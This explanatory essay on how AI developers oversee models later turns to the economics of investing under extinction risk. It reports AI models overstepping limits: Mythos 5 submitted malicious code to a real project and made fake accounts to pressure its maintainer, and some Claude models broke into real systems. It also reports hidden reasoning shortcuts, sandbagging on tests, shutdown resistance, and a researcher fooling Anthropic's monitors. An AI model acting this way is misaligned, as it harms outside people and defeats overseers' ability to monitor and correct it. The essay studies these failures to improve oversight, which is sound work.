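Companies increasingly use AI to check other AI, including in their own safety evaluations. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first produced. This resembles scalable oversight, but without the rules that are supposed to make the second copy's verdict trustworthy.

The immediate reason supervisors cannot judge the work is its amount, more than its difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Anthropic also says that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result, without having to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues found that regular contributors to open-source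 AI projects submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Better code may partly explain the drop, but reviewers are unlikely to be reading nearly three times as much code as carefully as before.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test a company's researchers rather than its model. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and call in the people responsible at short notice. The researchers must explain how it works, why they designed it that way and what the results mean, without an AI system answering for them. They don't have to explain what happens inside a neural network, because no one in the industry could. If the group fails, the company must pause any release that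 depends on the work until its staff understand it. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything.

The auditors don't have to examine every project. If staff don't understand a quarter of a company's projects, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such project. If the share is 5 per cent, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

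No AI company has tried these audits yet, and a company under pressure from its rivals could weaken them. They would also hold back superhuman research rather than oversee it. Once a system's work became too advanced for anyone to explain, it would fail every honest audit, and the company would have to stop the work or abolish the audits.

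## How developers check what a system is trying to do

Even if overseers could judge all of a system's work, they could not tell from it what the system was trying to achieve, because a system with an unwanted goal may do good work until it can gain more by misbehaving.

Developers therefore look for evidence in the reasoning a system writes down before it answers, the activity inside its network, and its behaviour in tests that give it a chance to misbehave. All this evidence is most useful when the system isn't trying to control what its developers see. A more capable system could control what they see better, so the evidence may get weaker as developers come to need it more.

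### Written reasoning

Leading models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI models can read it. This reasoning is informative because the models need it for long calculations. A language model passes each fragment of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before writing something down. To take more steps, it has to write out intermediate results and read them back, much as a person multiplies large numbers on paper.

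METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), none of them could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. A model planning an elaborate deception would therefore probably have to write part of the plan where a monitor could read it. A simple deception, such as leaving a failed test out of a summary, might need no written planning.

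A METR researcher also spent some weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors that watch the company's agents. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, which is reassuring only as long as models keep writing down what they plan to do.

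Google has shown how training can change that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that only passes the tests. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training run was small and did not contribute to any product.

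| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Cheating-related terms in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions that go with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Cheating had probably risen by about a quarter, although the model's language suggested that it had fallen by more than half. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it would have taken about 126 by the end, and the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

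The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so a monitor would soon have detected its habit of cheating. Such monitoring would be much less reliable against a single decisive act.

Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The companies that METR studied also told it that they had not intentionally trained reasoning to look legible. However, Google may not be the only company to have had an accident of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, has a heading about exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

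A model might also learn to control its reasoning without any such penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which showed the most self-preservation in the shutdown experiments, could control what appeared in its reasoning better than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not exist yet. Harmless-looking reasoning from this model is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions, though the ability alone doesn't show that the model hides anything.

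### Activity inside the network

Developers can also record what every part of a network does as it runs. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what this activity means. It doesn't require the model's cooperation, which is a major advantage.

The smallest parts of a neural network are called neurons. Each one multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. To find out what a neuron does, a researcher can collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. The researcher can get better evidence by changing the activation and seeing whether the model's answer changes, because this tests whether the network uses the neuron.

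Many researchers doubted they could learn much from studying single neurons, because networks seemed to store more concepts than they have neurons. Two neurons can store three concepts if the first concept activates one neuron, the second activates the other, and the third activates both. This rarely causes errors as long as the first two concepts seldom occur together, but a person who looks at either neuron alone sees it respond to two unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts, which is expensive and loses some of the information.

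Detecting a hidden aim is much harder than labelling neurons. If 90 per cent of neurons are readable and the rest are scattered at random, a computation that runs through 20 neurons has only a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of being readable all the way through. A label also doesn't show what the model is doing with a concept. A neuron that responds to deception might be active because the model is planning to lie, summarising a spy novel or warning somebody about a scam.

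Nobody has a collection of models with known hidden aims that arose by accident, so researchers have to plant such aims to practise finding them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rated highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents describing the preferences the model had learned to exploit, which an aim that arose by accident would not leave.

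A detector would also have to be extremely accurate, because serious plotting is presumably rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of episodes in which a model is plotting and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. If one episode in 10,000 involves plotting, a million episodes will produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Investigators would need another way to tell the correct alarms from the false ones.

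More capable networks will probably be harder to read, since they may use concepts that people have no words for. Developers could also make the problem worse by training a model until a detector stops flagging a bad aim. The training might remove the aim, or it might only teach the model to represent it in a form that the detector misses. The second outcome would repeat Google's accident inside the network, where people can't read the result.

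### Models that recognise a test

The most direct way to find out whether a system would misbehave is to give it an apparent opportunity and watch, as researchers did in the shutdown experiments. This works only if the system behaves in the test as it would in real use.

Suppose a model would misbehave in a proportion b of real situations, but it recognises a proportion q of tests and always behaves well in those. Testing will then show a misbehaviour rate of b(1 − q). If b is 10 per cent and the model never recognises a test, developers see the true rate of 10 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, they see 1 per cent, although the model is just as dangerous. Training that actually reduced misbehaviour from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would produce the same test result.

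Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a model that knows it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, says that such behaviour is now a major challenge to safety testing in practice. That is a firmer judgement than Uuk and colleagues reached about the models of mid-2025.

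### Reward seeking

Developers also run tests to identify a model's motive. A reward-seeking model tries to get a high score from whatever is grading it. In most training, the grader rewards what users want, so such a model behaves just like one that cares about users.

Researchers could try to tell the two motives apart by taking versions of a model from different stages of its training and teaching each one that its grader wants one thing and its users want another. They could then observe whether each version does what the grader wants or what the users want. If later versions favored the grader more, the additional training would be the most likely cause.

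The motive matters for control, because a reward-seeking model would have no reason to behave well when it was sure nobody was grading it. If it were capable enough, it might also find taking control of the grading easier than doing the work.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work on every task. Suppose a model trains equally on 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind will help in a thousandth of its training, while working out what the grader rewards and doing it will help in all of it. Developers can't easily avoid this by narrowing the training, because they are trying to build general-purpose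 systems.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training may have made these models more honest, but a reward-seeking model would also cheat less if its graders got better at catching it.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without its normal cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real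 people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation to test the obvious explanation, that the model thought everything was part of the exercise. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its arguments for this were invalid. AISI reports that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

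The model evidently had the information it needed but did not act on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and some similar ones to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Similarly, METR found that agents at four companies routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits in order to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

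The replays make test recognition harder to interpret. A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it believes nothing real is at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad results as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentioned a simulation, rather than dismissing them. This seems right, because Mythos 5 concluded on bad grounds that it was in a simulation when its targets were real. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

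Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The attack rate can't settle this. If the newer models attacked a fifth as often, for example, they might be five times safer, or they might be just as dangerous but behave well in the 80 per cent of tests they recognised.

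Developers may also take a long time to find out that something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company did not discover the fourth case, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The second search was thorough, but it could not have undone the damage if one of the earlier break-ins had caused irreversible harm.

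### Assembling the evidence into a safety case

None of this evidence is conclusive, so developers combine it in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each step of the argument is explicit, so a critic can identify which one fails. Engineers have long written safety cases for dangerous technologies.

Google DeepMind published such a case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did not try to prove that the model had good intentions. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend:

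1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and how it is being used.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found problems with both. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing it and stating the argument clearly, but they couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on a release or written it only as research.

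Google DeepMind supported the first premise by claiming that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. The reviewers responded with two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

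Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was below that threshold, but CrowdStrike's was well above it. Although CrowdStrike's was an accident, it still counts against the premise because it shows that one bad change can get past ordinary oversight and do enormous damage. A scheming model could make such a change and let people take it for a mistake.

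The evidence for the second premise came from tests. Barrett and colleagues judged that these gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a model without an ability fails a test 95 per cent of the time, and a model with the ability fails half the time because it hides the ability or lacks the tools it would have in real use. A failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by only 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.5).

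The reviewers also objected that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model fails a test on purpose. This matters especially in tests of situational awareness, because a model can sandbag only if it realises it is being tested. The models most likely to fake a failure are therefore the ones it is most important to detect.

Even a sound argument that a system is safe because it lacks an ability, such as understanding its own situation, would not last. Developers are working to add that ability because it makes an assistant a better product. The reviewers recommended that such an argument state which observations would make it invalid.

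### What METR's review implies for more capable systems

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report on the risk from misaligned models, rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company's rating was "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm.

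Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and those models' alignment test results. Four sources of evidence can be much stronger than one. If each would miss a badly misaligned model a third of the time, and they failed independently, all four would miss it only once in 81 times. But they may not be independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests would have exposed a hidden aim in those models, and a model that recognised one test might recognise others. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and lists this as a limit of its argument.

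Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

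The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Since Anthropic had some power over the text, the reviewers' criticisms are probably more informative than their agreement.

To see what their conclusion implies for a more capable system, suppose a catastrophe happens only if the system is misaligned, it can cause one, and the safeguards fail to stop it. The overall risk is the product of the three probabilities, each given that the earlier conditions hold. The figures below are invented.

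| | Misaligned | Capable of catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| More capable system | 10% | 80% | 50% | 4% |
| More capable system that also defeats safeguards more often | 10% | 80% | 90% | 7.2% |

In the second row, the risk rises 80-fold although the system's intentions are no worse and the safeguards work just as well. To bring the risk back to 0.05 per cent, the developer would have to reduce the chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and would need tests that could confirm the reduction. According to METR, Anthropic's methods can't yet support nearly that much confidence.

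The limits on what AI agents can do are already weakening. METR studied four companies in early 2026 and judged that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

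In November, METR had much fuller access to Anthropic's data and again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such capabilities were getting harder to measure. A developer who argues that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited has to know what those limits are, so this argument may become impossible to support before anyone can show that it no longer holds.

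## The argument that failed control makes investment returns worthless

METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and investors are paying AI companies to make more capable ones. In February 2026, David Krueger (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, warned a Canadian parliamentary committee about what would happen to those investors if the companies built a superintelligence they couldn't control. "If it kills everybody, it will kill the investors," he said, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said it would also kill the companies' owners and everyone in the committee room, and that it would no longer matter that people had built good businesses or cured cancer. In an essay he wrote the month before, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), he applied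 the same reasoning to all other preparations for AI, calling them meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

Yampolskiy thinks some people in the industry may be coming to the same view. In September, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he described staff at leading AI companies asking the government to help them slow down, perhaps because they had realised that they would not "personally benefit from creating something that kills everyone". The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses the same idea to defend people who dismiss the danger. He writes that they may want money and power but have far more interest in staying alive, so their disagreement is probably sincere.

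### Three claims

People can mean at least three things by this argument:

- the truism: returns are worth nothing to people who are dead;
- the investment claim: AI companies are therefore a bad investment;
- the priority claim: developers should therefore be able to control a superintelligence before anyone profits from building one.

The truism holds only for returns that investors haven't spent before control fails. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody in 2036 could still buy shares now, sell them in 2030 and enjoy the money for six years.

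Krueger told the committee that for anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence within a few years seriously, the investment is "certainly justified", except that the work is incredibly dangerous and shouldn't be happening. He is arguing for the priority claim, or for something stronger, and does not make the investment claim. He would stop production of the specialised chips that AI needs, and his essay calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence. Since he thinks control is impossible, a rule that control must come before profit would have the same effect as that ban.

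### From commercial success to superintelligence

The argument assumes that AI companies make their money by moving towards superintelligence. This is roughly true of the leading companies. MIRI notes that their stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do, which the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Krueger told the committee that these companies can pay such high salaries because investors expect them to build AGI and then superintelligence. Russell said in 2023 that the potential benefits of safe AGI were already attracting massive investment, and that more would come as the goal got closer.

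The argument applies less to AI as a whole. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* records another witness, the physicist Max Tegmark, praising AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that helps scientists discover drugs. AlphaFold can be superhuman at its one task even though it can't plan. Yampolskiy thinks people could get all the economic benefits they want from narrow systems like this. If he is right, the argument applies to a company trying to build a general superintelligence but hardly at all to one that sells software for reading X-rays.

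The argument also assumes that losing control is likely enough to matter, but estimates of the risk vary widely, and nobody has a method that could settle which is right. Belrose and Pope put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Krueger thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and Yampolskiy puts the chance above 99 per cent. MIRI quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He once called 10 per cent within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, and in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50 per cent.

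The priority claim can hold even if the probability of catastrophe is low, because a 0.1 per cent chance that 8 billion people die still means 8 million deaths on average. The investment claim is doubtful even if the probability is 50 per cent, for reasons that don't depend on how likely the catastrophe is.

### What happens to the owners

Economic arguments about AI often include a failure state, in which people lose control of AI and financial claims become worthless to their owners. Only some losses of control would make those claims worthless.

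| What follows the loss of control | The owners | Their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Dead | Worthless |
| An AI system takes whatever it wants | Alive, at least for a while | Valid on paper, but no court can enforce them |
| An AI system takes a regular cut of what people produce | Alive | Worth whatever the system leaves |
| Gradual disempowerment | Alive, and possibly richer | Still pay out, but carry less and less influence |
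| A contained incident | Alive | Intact, apart from fines, lawsuits and repairs |

Only extinction and outright seizure are clearly failure states. If the chance of a serious loss of control were 20 per cent, and half of those cases left property more or less intact, the chance of a failure state would be 10 per cent. Yampolskiy's host, Nate Hagens, suggested that a catastrophe that killed most people but spared the owners might leave them with enough reason to carry on.

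The economist Joshua Gans argues that a superintelligence might have no reason to kill people. He wrote this after a conference on the economics of advanced AI, where quite a few people thought a superintelligence might wipe out humanity for fear that humanity would destroy it. Gans replied that AI is too valuable to people for them to slow it down, and that they would have the same reason not to threaten a superintelligence. It would then have no need to kill them in self-defence. On this view, a superintelligence becomes dangerous only once people no longer find it economically valuable.

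This argument addresses one motive well but leaves much of the danger unanswered. People may value AI in general and still threaten a particular system, since companies routinely retire a model when they have a better one. Self-defence is also only one reason a superintelligence might harm people. If it used their land and electricity for its own purposes, it could kill them through neglect, even if they valued it. Gans's argument also doesn't restore human control. When people asked whether he would really be happy to be ruled by a superintelligence, he replied by asking whether they had seen the humans, apparently meaning that human rule may be no better.

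Others argue the reverse, that people would be valuable to the AI. Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, drawn from a book by Gregory Stock, makes this claim. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, works out when this value would protect people. He assumes a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and wants something people produce, such as zinc. If governments can punish theft, the AI will trade for it. If governments can't, but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it will take only part of their output, since taking everything would drive them away.

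If there is no rival either, the result depends on how much the superintelligence cares about the future. Suppose it can seize 100 tonnes of zinc this year, after which discouraged people will produce only enough for it to seize 10 tonnes a year. Alternatively, it can tax them and get 40 tonnes every year. Let δ be the value it puts on a tonne next year compared with a tonne now. Taxing is better if

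40 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 10δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. A machine that can keep copies of itself indefinitely would probably be more patient than that. Even one that gets a single chance to take anything might hold back. People could refuse to produce more than they need for themselves until it pays in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things together: people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't escape it, and it is short-sighted. He also warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers favour as a safety measure, could backfire.

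All of this depends on the superintelligence getting more from people than it could get by replacing them. Thompson points out that even if it could mine zinc better than anyone, it might prefer to work on harder problems and leave the mining to people. Comparative advantage does imply that human labour would be worth something, but it may be worth less than the resources needed to keep the person alive. If someone's work is worth $10 a day to the machine, but the land and energy that keep that person alive would be worth $50 a day to it for other uses, the machine loses $40 a day by keeping them alive.

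Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar reply in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to their book. A person working with a chess program used to be a familiar example of successful partnership. They write that such a team still plays better than a person alone but now plays worse than the program alone. People could likewise be useful for many things without being the best available option for any of them.

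Thompson shows that a misaligned superintelligence need not be destructive, and that losing control of it would not automatically make property worthless. But a shareholder who lives under an AI that takes 40 per cent of everything keeps the other 60 per cent only for as long as this suits the AI, because no contract or court could stop it from taking more.

### Why the risk cancels out

Suppose that every step so far is right, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of a failure state whatever any one person does. An investor is choosing between a share in an AI company, which will be worth $200 if civilisation survives, and a share in a supermarket chain, which will be worth $150. Both will be worth nothing in the failure state. Their expected values are $180 (0.9 × 200) and $135 (0.9 × 150), so the AI share is worth a third more, as it would be if there were no risk of failure. The same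 is true at a 50 per cent risk, where the expected values are $100 and $75.

The 10 per cent appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The investment claim fails because an investment is bad only if some alternative is better, and no alternative pays people who are dead. Traders understood this during the Cold War. Today in the Markets retells stockbroker Art Cashin's story about advice he got from an older colleague in 1962. The colleague told him to buy when he heard that missiles were flying, because if he was wrong to buy, the trade would never clear.

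The economist Alex Tabarrok made this argument about nuclear war in FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017). An investor who expects one company to do badly can sell its shares and buy another's, but one who expects a nuclear war has nothing sensible to buy, because bond markets may not exist afterwards and there may be nobody left to enforce a title to land. The only other option is to spend the money now, which is an expensive mistake if the war doesn't come, and each extra purchase brings less pleasure than the last.

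Calm markets are therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. In *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, Burdekin and Siklos (2022) study the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, perhaps the closest the world has come to nuclear war. They cite an estimate that American shares fell by about 7 per cent and had recovered most of that by the time the Soviet Union backed down. Investors may have thought war very unlikely, or they may have kept their shares because no other investment would have protected them in a nuclear war. Similarly, high prices for AI shares can reflect investors' hope that AI will go well, but we can't infer from them how likely AI is to kill those investors.

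The risk does change how much it makes sense to save. Suppose someone has $100,000 to spend over this decade and the next, gets the same benefit from every doubling of spending, and would normally save half. If there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies before the next decade, the best amount to save falls from $50,000 to about $47,400. If the chance is 50 per cent, the best amount is about $33,300. These amounts are the same whatever return the savings earn.

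Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that an expected extinction should raise interest rates across the economy, because if enough people saved less, borrowers would have to offer more to attract money. Direct evidence is scarce, so they look at people who learn how long they are likely to live. When a new AIDS treatment became available in Malawi, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

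*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that extinction should affect saving differently from an ordinary risk of death. People who expect to die may still save for their children, but extinction removes that reason too. The paradox is that acknowledging the risk can make people less willing to pay to prevent it, because prevention is a kind of saving that requires giving something up now for a future they have come to doubt.

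### When it does not quite cancel

The cancellation is exact only if the failure state is as likely in the worlds where AI shares do well as in the worlds where they do badly. That seems wrong, since AI powerful enough to make its owners very rich is also more likely to be powerful enough to kill them. Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) includes this link in a model of share prices. Investors in the model pay extra for AI shares as insurance against AI taking their jobs, because the shares pay most when the jobs disappear. The risk of extinction makes this insurance less valuable, because extinction would happen in those same worlds. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, and Chen admits in the preface that one of its propositions is wrong as stated. The result about extinction is separate and follows from simple arithmetic.

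A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose AI has a 40 per cent chance of becoming very powerful. An AI share will be worth $300 if it does and $50 if it doesn't. An ordinary share will be worth $120 either way.

| Risk of extinction | Expected value of AI share | Expected value of ordinary share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 | $120 |
| 10%, equally likely with or without powerful AI | $135 | $108 |
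| 10%, only if AI becomes very powerful | $120 | $108 |
| 20%, only if AI becomes very powerful | $90 | $96 |

When the risk is spread evenly, the AI share keeps its full 25 per cent advantage. When the same risk comes only with powerful AI, the advantage shrinks to 11 per cent, and if the risk rises to 20 per cent, the ordinary share is the better buy. A weak version of the investment claim can therefore be true. But it is an odd warning, because it gives a selfish investor a reason to bet on AI disappointing, but no reason to make powerful AI safer.

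### What one investor costs everybody else

So far the risk has been assumed to be the same whatever the investor does. The priority claim holds only if investment makes a catastrophe more likely. Krueger's evidence to the committee broadly supports that. Training a leading system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so nobody can do it without investors, and more money buys more chips and researchers.

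Suppose, using invented figures, that another $1 trillion of investment would raise the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, and that each dollar contributes equally. An investor who puts in $100,000 supplies one ten-millionth of the money, and so adds one ten-millionth of 9 percentage points to the risk, or 9 in a billion.

Governments price small changes in the risk of death at about $10 million per life. At that price, the investor's own extra risk of dying costs nine cents, so an investment likely to make even a few dollars of profit is worth making on selfish grounds. But the same 9-in-a-billion risk applies to everyone on Earth. Across 8 billion people, that is 72 expected deaths, or a cost of $720 million from a $100,000 investment. The 72 deaths are an average, since the investment will almost certainly kill nobody but has a tiny chance of leading to everyone's death.

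An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Factory smoke is the usual example, and the factory's owner breathes a little of it too. Krueger is right that the investors would also die if control failed, but their deaths would be a minute part of the harm, so an appeal to their self-interest leaves out almost all of it.

Even very large investors would have little selfish reason to stop. Someone who invested $10 billion would add 0.09 percentage points to the risk. If they valued their life at $10 million, that would be a personal cost of $9,000. Someone that rich might value their life a thousand times more highly, but the cost would then be $9 million, still less than 0.1 per cent of the investment.

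The assumption that each dollar contributes equally favors the argument. Someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company, although the demand helps the company sell new shares at a better price. Other investors might also have supplied the money anyway. If they would have supplied nine tenths of it, the 72 expected deaths fall to about seven. An investor could also reduce the risk by backing a careful developer against a reckless one, provided this didn't just make the race faster. The externality is real if AI investment raises the risk at all, but nobody knows how large it is.

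Replaceability also explains why the people in charge don't stop. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell believes every head of a leading AI company wants to disarm. One who did so alone would lose the company's position to competitors, and investors would immediately have them removed. Yampolskiy describes the same problem and concludes that everyone has to stop together. Krueger told the committee that the companies' leaders are wrong to think this can't be done, since a government that controlled the supply of chips could slow all the companies at once.

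A government could take Krueger's point about self-interest seriously in a way that a person with $100,000 cannot, because a state would bear much more of the harm. With the invented figures, 9 extra percentage points of risk would mean about 30 million expected deaths in the United States alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest if the state thinks losing control would harm it more than winning the race would benefit it. The case for a moratorium is stronger if the winner's advantage is small or if nobody is sure that superintelligence can be built. The paper accepts that governments still mostly compete.

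### If control succeeds

OpenAI used to warn investors that their returns might not be worth much even if developers solved the control problem, whereas the priority claim suggests that investors could then collect their returns safely. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* quotes a warning on the company's website that it might be hard to predict "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The operating agreement of the subsidiary that took outside money advised treating an investment "in the spirit of a donation", as the lawyer Rose Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours. The Japanese company SoftBank was nonetheless leading a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion while the warning was on the site.

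The warning was probably more about abundance than disaster. An extra $100,000 doubles the wealth of someone who has $100,000, but adds only 1 per cent to the wealth of someone who has $10 million. If AI made everybody that rich, an investor's gains would buy very little that the neighbours didn't already have. Returns would then matter most if AI were profitable but neither killed people nor made them all rich. Chen's model also allows for AI to make its owners rich and most people poorer, in which case money would matter more than ever.

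OpenAI restructured in October 2025. All its shareholders now own the same ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current account of the arrangement, omits the warning. The uncertainty the warning described remains, because the restructuring didn't make the economy after AGI any easier to predict.

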